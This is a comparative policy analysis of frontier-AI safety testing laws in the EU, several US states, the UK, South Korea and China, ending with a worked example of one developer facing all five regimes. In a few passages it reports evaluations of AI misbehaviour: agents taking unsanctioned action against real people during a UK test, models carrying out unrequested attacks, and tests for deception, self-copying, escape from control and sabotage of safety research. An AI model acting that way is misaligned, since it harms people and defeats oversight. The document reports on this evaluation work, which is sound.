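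Illinois adopted the same duties in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, and is the only one of the three states to also require an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the duties on frameworks, disclosure and risk assessment. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

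Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this auditor reads the unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor does not have to test the model, so it could give a clean report to a developer that promised to run a weak test and ran it properly. Europe's outside evaluator would have to run its own tests and might find what the weak test had missed.

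An audit could still help foreign regulators by confirming that the developer ran the tests it described. Illinois also requires risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable, so software could collect and compare them, though the Act does not prescribe a common format. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because accountants often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience of formal audits.

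Two more California laws, both signed in September 2026, address who may evaluate AI systems. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private organizations that would certify developers' safety measures, and AB 1405 as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with the state. A list of approved or enrolled firms could help a foreign regulator find testers, but how well it shows their competence depends on what the state checks before listing them.

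### Where one regime can rely on another

The EU AI Act's provision on mutual recognition does not cover the evaluations that trigger legal duties for general-purpose models. Article 39 lets assessment bodies outside the EU do the work of European "notified bodies" if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. Notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some medical products, before they go on sale. The Act gives them no role in checking general-purpose models, whose developers answer directly to the Commission.

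One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, uses stronger language. It cites the trade agreement on technical barriers and says the Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. But it too concerns conformity assessment bodies. Even if an agreement under Article 39 let a Canadian body check a high-risk system for the European market, the AI Office could still ask for new tests of the model inside it.

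The Code is more flexible in practice. Signatories need not repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and the chapter does not limit this to tests run for the EU. If UK AISI had already tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the developer could apparently use that work in its European Model Report, provided the test met the Code's standards and the developer had enough detail to report it properly. The AI Office could disagree and investigate. This falls short of recognition because no government promises to accept the results, but it would spare the developer from repeating the test.

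The Code also says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. When they list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from the Network if the AI Office has endorsed it for this purpose. This requirement could lead developers in several countries to look for the same dangers, but it does not specify how to test for them or oblige the AI Office to accept the results.

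The American states accept only federal rules in place of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the federal document then meets the incident-reporting section of the state's law, SB 53. This arrangement does not cover the duties on frameworks, thresholds and published assessments, which are in a different section, so those duties would remain however rigorous a federal testing programme was. New York also accepts a designated equivalent standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

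Illinois offers much more. Its emergency management agency has to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets four conditions:

- Its rules on reporting serious incidents are at least as strict.
- It does not have to require reports to Illinois itself.
- It aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways that are substantially equivalent.
- It requires equally strict independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting.

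A developer that follows such a document complies with the whole Illinois Act, including the parts on testing. Under this unilateral equivalence, a developer that chose to follow otherwise voluntary federal guidance and then broke it would violate Illinois law.

The White House's executive order of June 2026 would not meet these conditions, because its review of new models is voluntary and it requires no independent audit. None of the state clauses covers a foreign law, so a developer cannot meet its duties in Illinois by showing that it complied with the EU AI Act, though it can reuse the evidence. All three states require developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. A developer could adopt an international test method to satisfy this requirement, but the laws do not guarantee that this would be enough.

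### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

A federal law could displace the state laws, which American lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and set out ways to withhold federal money from states with rules the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law to replace the states' rules, according to CSIS. An executive order generally cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends mostly on Congress and the courts.

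On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would set a uniform national standard requiring risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (public descriptions of a model). The duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). If Congress passed such a law and it displaced the state rules, a developer would face one American regime instead of three. If the state rules remained, Illinois might be able to designate the federal law as equivalent.

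The states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of models above it to report red-teaming results to the federal government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 did not restore the duty. On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie report still described the federal government as grappling with questions similar to California's.

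Federal testing can already limit what the states learn. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer's agreement with CAISI barred it from disclosing a test result, the developer could argue that it need not include that result in its California report. The public would have no way to know whether the report omitted the most alarming tests.

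### What must be tested, by whom and against what limit

The table lists the duties of a large developer whose model is above both compute thresholds. The European column applies to a developer that has also signed the Code.

| | European Union | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | As in California |
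| Test method | State of the art, with elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker's | Whatever the developer's framework describes | As in California |
| Tester | The developer, and usually an outside evaluator | The developer, which must say how far outsiders took part | The developer; from 2028 an auditor checks compliance |
| Limit | Measurable tiers set by the developer, with a safety margin | Thresholds set by the developer | Thresholds set by the developer |
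| Who sees the results | The AI Office gets the full report; the public may get a summary | The public gets a summary | The public gets a machine-readable summary and a redacted audit report |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations |

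A developer could probably satisfy all four laws with one programme of tests designed for the EU and a few additions. The developer would also have to test for crimes such as extortion by a model acting alone, compare the model's help with information that is already public, and keep assessing models that it uses only internally. A programme designed for California alone would be more likely to fail to meet the EU's requirements, because the developer would also need tests for manipulation and for help to human hackers, stronger elicitation, and usually an outside evaluator.

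Mutual recognition among these jurisdictions would change little at present, because the states run no tests of their own and the EU accepts evidence from developers and outside evaluators wherever they are based. It would matter more if the AI Office began to evaluate models regularly or if Congress gave CAISI a compulsory role.

The limits are harder to share because they vary between companies as well as governments. Suppose two Californian developers each score 50% on the same test. One has promised extra safeguards above 40%, and the other above 60%. Only the first has to add them, and both comply with SB 53. In Europe, the AI Office could ask the second developer to justify its higher limit. A foreign government that treated compliance with SB 53 as compliance with its own law would have to accept both limits.

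## What the United Kingdom, South Korea and China require developers to test

The European and American laws require developers to assess dangerous abilities but let them choose the tests and the limits. No British law requires anyone to test a frontier model. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks but doesn't specify a test. China specifies a test, including the number of questions and the pass mark, but it mostly checks what a chatbot tells the public and does not measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

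### What UK AISI tests

UK AISI tests models before and after release, with the developers' consent. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to a parliamentary answer by Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the government usually does not say which ones. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government does not give "a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities. So if UK AISI publishes nothing about a model, a foreign regulator cannot tell whether the institute found nothing, kept its findings private or never had the model.

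According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the institute tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, affect society through means such as manipulation, or act on their own in ways that limit human oversight. It also tried to break models' safeguards. It chose these areas because the potential harm was greatest or because government had special expertise. It has since added others, such as whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which it reported on in April 2026, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

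The institute's cheapest method is a set of questions that software marks automatically. To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the institute often gives it tools and asks it to find information hidden in a target computer, which makes success easy to score. Experts also probe models by hand, and the institute sometimes runs human uplift studies. Because companies often want results shortly before a launch, the institute planned to arrange these methods in tiers.

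| Tier | When the institute uses it | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To find possible concerns quickly | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard test | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

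UK AISI called this plan its "ideal end state", so not every test since then will have followed it. Under the plan, a worrying result leads only to more work for the institute and places no duty on the developer.

A foreign regulator would have to know which tier of testing a result came from. Suppose UK AISI reports that a model raised no concern about chemical weapons. That finding is much stronger if experts spent several weeks on the model than if it had only a light test. The institute warned that light tests have low accuracy and may miss the best a model can do, and it did not know how well they predict the results of more expensive tests.

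### What the institute publishes, and what follows from a bad result

UK AISI publishes some results on named models. In 2026 these included evaluations of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. The institute also disclosed a failure during one of its own routine cyber tests, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It later changed its security.

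Most of the 2026 posts on named models concern cyberattacks or agents that misbehave. The two October posts on chemistry and biology cover a safeguard for open-weight protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. A country relying on Britain's public results would therefore learn a good deal about hacking but little about whether a particular chatbot helps with biological weapons. To learn that, it would probably need a private arrangement with the institute or the developer.

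A bad result has no legal consequence. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings feed into the institute's work with companies, national security partners and other countries, and help companies decide about deployment. If UK AISI found, a week before launch, that a model gives serious help with making a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and recommend safeguards, and ministers could complain. The developer could still release the model if it thought its existing safeguards were good enough. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that in October 2026 Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but he had no power to make them comply.

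In 2024 the institute thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. It hoped eventually to define dangerous levels of ability that "should trigger certain actions", and to decide in advance which test results would show that a model had reached them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

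Recognition between Britain and the EU would therefore be almost entirely one-way. The AI Office could use a British result when judging whether a developer has met its European duties. Britain could also accept a European result, but the developer has no British testing duty for it to satisfy.

### Whether Britain will legislate

The UK government has talked about an AI law since at least 2025. In June of that year an MP asked whether ministers would make testing before release compulsory. Feryal Clark, then a minister, answered in July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", in another exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a statutory one, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the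 age of AI*, on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, is the closest the United Kingdom has to a bill that could impose duties on AI developers. Ministers are looking at whether it could help them identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told ITPro that the October plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services. Polo's criticism seems fair, and such a duty would not require anyone to test a model.

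The committee of MPs wants much more, and on 18 November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers would also have to reassess a system after a material change in its abilities, safeguards or use. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator could delay or ban a release.

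Under such a law, UK AISI's tests could become trigger evaluations. The committee wants to keep the institute separate from the regulator, which might make developers less reluctant to cooperate with it than they have been with the EU's AI Office, which can penalize developers as well as test their models. But if the regulator acted on the institute's findings, developers would have much the same reason to be careful about what they showed the institute.

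The committee can only recommend a bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One is that independent experts should check whether developers are managing risks, perhaps from inside the companies. The principles are meant to start an international discussion before Britain's G20 presidency, when Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact". For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could matter more than a new British law to a government without testers.

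### Which models the Korean law covers

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act's safety duties for frontier AI came after the EU's duties for the most powerful models, which had applied since August 2025, although the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Korean officials nonetheless called their country's duties a world first, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

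Under the Act, developers face transparency rules mainly for generative AI, safety duties for "high-performance" AI, and wider duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where mistakes can seriously affect people, such as in health care or hiring. One system can fall into more than one of these categories, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. For example, a developer could owe the safety duties because of a model's size and further duties because hospitals use it.

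Only the duties for high-performance AI resemble the frontier laws elsewhere. They apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The American states use the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's. The Korean rules also consider how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are, but these conditions can only exclude systems above the threshold. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would therefore not be covered, whereas the European Commission could designate a model below the EU's threshold.

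Critics think the South Korean government intended the law to cover few companies. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the decree narrowed the law to the fewest possible companies. Epoch AI counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026, which supports this reading.

### What a developer must do and file in South Korea

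A developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life cycle, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Article 32 of the Act sets out these duties and leaves the details of how to carry them out to the ministry.

Neither the Act nor the decree names a test, a list of dangers or a passing score. The word "assess" could cover a large human uplift study or a short set of questions. Whether the duty applies depends on the amount of computation, not on any evaluation result. An evaluation could still lead to a further duty, because a developer that finds a serious risk has to reduce it, and the ministry can order a developer to correct a violation.

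The Act also contains no rule for accepting foreign test results, but Article 32 does not require the tests to take place in South Korea. A developer could therefore submit results from a test it had commissioned for its European report, much as the European Code lets it reuse earlier work. The ministry could find the evidence insufficient and ask for more.

An earlier draft of the decree let the ministry skip an investigation when it already had enough data, according to The Asia Business Daily. A thorough British or European report might help to meet that condition, but the draft covered investigations in general and did not say that a foreign report would be enough.

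The Act applies to foreign developers whose conduct abroad affects the Korean market or Korean users. A company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative once its revenue or number of Korean users is large enough. Under the draft decree, the representative could be a company or law firm based in South Korea. The representative can submit the safety results on the developer's behalf, so the developer does not need a laboratory in the country.

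### How South Korea enforces the duties

South Korea's penalties are small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying the ministry's order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry could fine a developer for a poor risk assessment only if the developer refused an order to improve it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about fifty times as high.

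The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for these fines, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, which would delay them until at least January 2027. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A developer above the threshold therefore has to assess its model and file the results now, but is unlikely to be fined during the grace period for doing so poorly.

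The filings can be useful to other governments even though the penalties are weak. If several developers file, Korean officials will have some of the few accounts held by any government of how companies assess their largest models. But because the law sets no common test, two filings may be as hard to compare as the early Hiroshima reports were. The ministry could change this without a new law by specifying what a risk assessment must contain. If the requirement were close to the European Model Report, developers could send nearly the same document to Korean and European regulators.

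### Filing a chatbot in China

China's main rules on chatbots are its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a phrase broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. The process works roughly as follows:

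1. The provider assesses its training data, its model's answers and its safety procedures, or hires another firm to do so.
2. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with materials such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office reviews the materials and can try the service itself.
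4. The national regulator reviews the case, and the provider can open the service once the filing succeeds.

A company that only connects its app to a model that has already been through this process usually has to complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

These rules have no compute threshold. A small model behind a public chatbot has to go through the process, while a far more powerful one that a company uses only for its own research does not. California, by contrast, ignores small models but asks large developers to report risks from the models they use internally.

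A failed assessment can stop a service from launching, which is a more direct consequence than any trigger evaluation has in Europe or America. The Measures also cover services from abroad, and the regulator can have other agencies block those that break the rules. The Measures do not provide for accepting a foreign assessment.

### The question banks and pass marks

The test is in a separate document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), which the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued in February 2024. A national standard with nearly the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a company may in theory use another method. In practice, officials judge filings against the standard, and few companies are likely to risk using a different one.

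The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex or occupation. Five are commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialized services such as medical advice.

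Testing begins with the training data. The provider rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of those items must be acceptable.

For the model's answers, the provider writes three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

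| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

For the first bank, the provider checks answers with human readers, a keyword search and classification software. Each of the three checks has to reach 90%. These are the 2024 figures. The 2025 standard follows the same design, but a company preparing a filing now should take every number from the newer text.

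A chatbot that refused every question would pass the second test perfectly but fail the third, where it may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions. The questions in the third test, which the chatbot should answer, cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as personal matters such as age and health. Without them, the safest way for a company to pass would be to make its chatbot refuse anything that mentioned China.

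A model can meet the overall pass mark despite a serious weakness. The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk involving socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on one of those risks, and the model answers all 50 unacceptably. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If every other answer were acceptable, the model would score about 97.5% and pass easily.

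Providers also write their own questions, so two companies could pass with question banks of quite different difficulty. A Chinese regulator can partly correct for this by reading the bank and asking its own questions, but a foreign regulator that saw only the final percentages could not.

### Why the Chinese result says little about dangerous abilities

The 2024 document does tell providers to pay attention to more extreme dangers: AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for them.

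The content test also differs from most of UK AISI's tests because it checks how a finished service responds with its refusals and filters working. When UK AISI looks for dangerous abilities, it may deliberately break those safeguards to see what the model can do without them. Suppose a model knows a great deal about making viruses more infectious, but its developer has trained it to refuse such questions. It could pass the Chinese test and still worry UK AISI's testers, and both results would be correct. A weaker model with no dangerous knowledge could fail the Chinese test by giving an unacceptable account of a historical event.

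An agreement between Britain and China to recognize each other's results would help neither government much, even if they trusted each other completely. Britain would learn little about weapons from a Chinese filing, and a British cyber evaluation would not cover any of the three Chinese question banks. Even with a common report, the developer would have to run both tests because they measure different things.

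### China's voluntary work on frontier risks

Some Chinese researchers do test for the dangers that concern the EU and Britain. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the first version of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework is voluntary for developers.

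The first version works much like the safety frameworks of American companies. It defines "red lines", levels of danger that developers should not allow, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. A model that crosses neither is in a green zone, where normal release and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled use. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. This is close to a trigger evaluation, except that the duties would bind only developers that adopted the framework as their own.

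In 2025 the laboratory tried the approach on a range of recent models. It tested for cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, models that copy themselves, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between models. No model had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that they were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the choice of tests is now more informative than the scores. Several of these tests would fit into a European Model Report, but none is part of the Chinese filing.

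Support for this kind of testing extends beyond the two organizations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also proposes that countries coordinate their evaluations to make the results comparable. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but the report does not represent the position of those companies or of the Chinese government. It is therefore evidence of interest among experts, but does not indicate that the filing rules will change.

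Other governments can already test China's open-weight models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. In a separate 2026 comparison, AISI found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Chinese regulators could read these results too, but their filing process gives them no particular reason to ask for them.

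## One model under five regimes

A hypothetical developer that sells in all five places could meet most of its duties with one programme of tests, written up in several ways. Only China would require a separate test.

### A model trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and builds a general chatbot on it. The company plans to release the chatbot on 1 March 2027 in the European Union, California, New York, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and no American order blocks the model's sale abroad, as one did for two Anthropic models in June 2026.

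California and New York share a row in the table because their testing duties are similar. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the testing organization METR's guide for laboratory staff, that New York requires a more detailed safety framework than California does. So a framework written for New York should usually satisfy California too.

| Regime | Does it cover the model? | Dangers to test | Who runs the test | Who sets the limit | What the company hands over, and when |
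|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the company identifies | The company, and usually an outside evaluator | The company; the AI Office can challenge it | Notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold; a full report by release; updates later |
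| California and New York | Yes, above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone, escape from control | The company | The company, in its published framework | A public summary at release; in California, also regular summaries about internal use |
| United Kingdom | No law applies | UK AISI's choice | UK AISI, if the company agrees | Nobody | Nothing by law; perhaps early access to the model |
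| South Korea | Probably, at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more | None named | The company | The company, since the law names no limit | The results of its risk assessment, to the science ministry |
| China | Yes, as a public chatbot | 31 kinds of unacceptable content | The company or a firm it hires | A national standard | The assessment, test questions and blocked keywords, before launch |

The European duties start long before the others. The model passes the EU's threshold after 2.5% of its training and the American states' threshold after 25%. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the EU's threshold, so that period could begin before training does. To give evaluators the Code's 20 working days before a release on 1 March, the company would have to hand over the model by 1 February.

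If the company had refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, it could have tried to show compliance with the EU AI Act by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Kodama and Chen quote European Commission guidelines under which such companies should expect more requests for information and access to their models. Refusing to sign could therefore lead to more repeated testing.

### Which tests the company can reuse

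The next table sorts the main tests by how much of the work the company can use again.

| Test | Who could use the result | How far the company can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers plan dangerous laboratory work, some with the model and some with only an internet search | EU, California, New York, South Korea | Run once |
| The model attacks a simulated network alone | EU, California, New York, South Korea | Run once |
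| The model tries to escape its operators' control | EU, California, New York, South Korea | Run once |
| The model helps a moderately skilled hacker | EU, South Korea | Run once, but report separately from the attacks it makes alone |
| The model, acting alone, attempts extortion or theft | California, New York, South Korea, probably the EU | Run once, but describe it to the EU as a loss of control |
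| The model tries to manipulate people | EU, and South Korea if the company includes it | Only the EU requires it |
| The finished chatbot answers three banks of questions | China | Only China requires it |

South Korea appears in most rows because the company can file what it prepared for the EU there.

The company can reuse some of these tests only if it plans them with every law in mind. If volunteers in the comparison group could use an older chatbot, the trial would measure how much the new model adds to the old one. California's definition depends on how much the model adds to public information, so the company might need a new trial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this problem by using the tools that people had in 2021, before ChatGPT, as the baseline.

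Other changes affect only the report. The company can produce both the AI Office's detailed report and the American public summaries from the same logs if its testers record enough the first time. If they keep only the final scores, they may have to repeat tests they already did well.

The Chinese test would be almost entirely extra work. Under the 2024 version of the standard, the company writes at least 3,000 questions and checks at least 1,600 answers and 4,000 items of training data. If it takes ten minutes to write a question, two minutes to check an answer and one minute to check an item of data, the total is about 620 hours, or between 15 and 16 weeks for one person. The work would probably take longer, since the company also has to change its chatbot until it passes, but it could reuse most of the questions for its next model.

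### A smaller model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Now suppose the same company also sells a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

- The EU covers it, because it is at five times the European threshold.
- China covers it if the company offers it as a public chatbot, since the Chinese rules have no compute threshold.
- California, New York and South Korea do not, because it is at half their threshold.
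- UK AISI may still ask to test it.

The company saves three sets of paperwork but hardly any testing, because the tests for the EU include nearly everything the other three would have required. It may save more through an exception in the Code, under which it need not hire an outside evaluator again if it has already assessed the larger model and can show that the smaller one is about as safe.

Coverage can change after release. California counts later training towards its threshold, so if the company used another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to improve the smaller model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and California's duties would apply. A company near the threshold therefore has to track the computation it uses to improve existing models.

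Other tests for which models are covered would have produced different results. Suppose the company made the smaller model by distillation, training it to imitate a larger one. According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's law would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation, but the legislature dropped that provision. A bill in Michigan would cover a model if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computation for it and more than $100 million on models over the previous year. Both of the company's models would probably meet that test. The bill would also require outside evaluation, but it was still far from final approval when CSIS wrote about it in mid-2026.

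### Duplicate work and conflicting rules

The five regimes create some duplication, which means doing the same work twice, but their testing rules do not conflict. A conflict would be more serious, because no single test could satisfy two laws on the same question.

Most of the duplication comes from voluntary testing rather than from having five sets of laws. For example, the company would test the larger model's ability to attack computer networks, and so would the outside evaluator it hired under the European Code. CAISI and UK AISI might each test it too, under voluntary agreements. If each of the four teams put six people on the work for 20 working days, the total would be 96 person-weeks, of which legal duties would account for only 48.

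If CAISI and UK AISI accepted each other's results, one of them could skip its test, saving 24 person-weeks. The governments would save most of that time, though the company's engineers would have one fewer team to support. The company would save more if UK AISI's work also counted as the outside evaluation under the Code, which the Code appears to allow. That would remove another 24 person-weeks. The AI Office would have to be satisfied with the evaluator, but no treaty between governments would be needed.

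These figures are illustrative. OpenAI does not state what testing costs in its framework, and the cost would vary greatly between an automated set of questions and a trial with volunteers. Some of the repetition is also deliberate. The Code requires an outside evaluator because the company may have missed something, so a cheaper programme with only one tester would not be equivalent.

The European and American tests do not conflict, because both sets of rules mostly set minimums. The company can use the stronger elicitation that the Code requires and still comply in California. It can also apply its strictest limit everywhere. For example, if it promised extra safeguards at 40% in one place and 60% in another, it could add them for everyone at 40%.

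Similarly, if a serious incident fell under several reporting rules, the company could meet all the deadlines by reporting within the shortest one. Kodama and Chen list European deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California shortens its usual 15 days to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, a model's deception of its testers is not a reportable incident if the evaluation was designed to provoke deception.

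China's rules come closer to creating a conflict. The Chinese test requires the chatbot's filters to be working, and European evaluators may need to test it without them, but the company can test both versions. The content of the answers is harder to reconcile. An account of Chinese politics that passes the Chinese test might seem misleading to users in Germany, so the company may have to offer different versions in the two countries. It would then have to maintain both and check them after every major update.

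Secrecy could also cause a conflict, but California's exception for federal contracts and the Code's exception for national security laws would let the company withhold a secret result without breaking either set of rules. The regulators would then know less about the model.

An American export order might cause a real conflict. If an order like the one of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using the model before release, the company could not hire a European evaluator, but it could still meet the Code's requirement by hiring an American firm with American staff.

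### What developers have published

Developers already describe their testing in much this way. OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The document serves as the safety framework that California law requires and as the public summary, for the EU, of a fuller framework under the Code. OpenAI also records each model's results in what it treats as one kind of report, called a "Safety and Security Model Report" for Europe and a "Transparency Report" for California.

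OpenAI also combines the two lists of dangers. It takes manipulation from the European list and the thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from California's. Its loss-of-control category includes a model acting alone in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The company can therefore use one set of categories for both regimes.

Some differences remain. OpenAI promises to update its model reports only for models that the EU AI Act covers. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It may run lighter tests in between. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California and another, based in Ireland, for compliance in the EU.

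Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 offers better evidence because it reports tests of an actual model. Anthropic says it tested the model's risks as outlined in its voluntary safety policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers California's law and the EU's Code. Outside evaluators tested versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic could also use one set of ability tests for both products.

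The compliance framework covers more risks than the voluntary policy. According to Anthropic, the policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. The framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and manipulation. Anthropic already studied some of these dangers, so the law may not have been its reason for testing for them. But a foreign regulator that read only the voluntary policy would miss some of the risks the company assesses.

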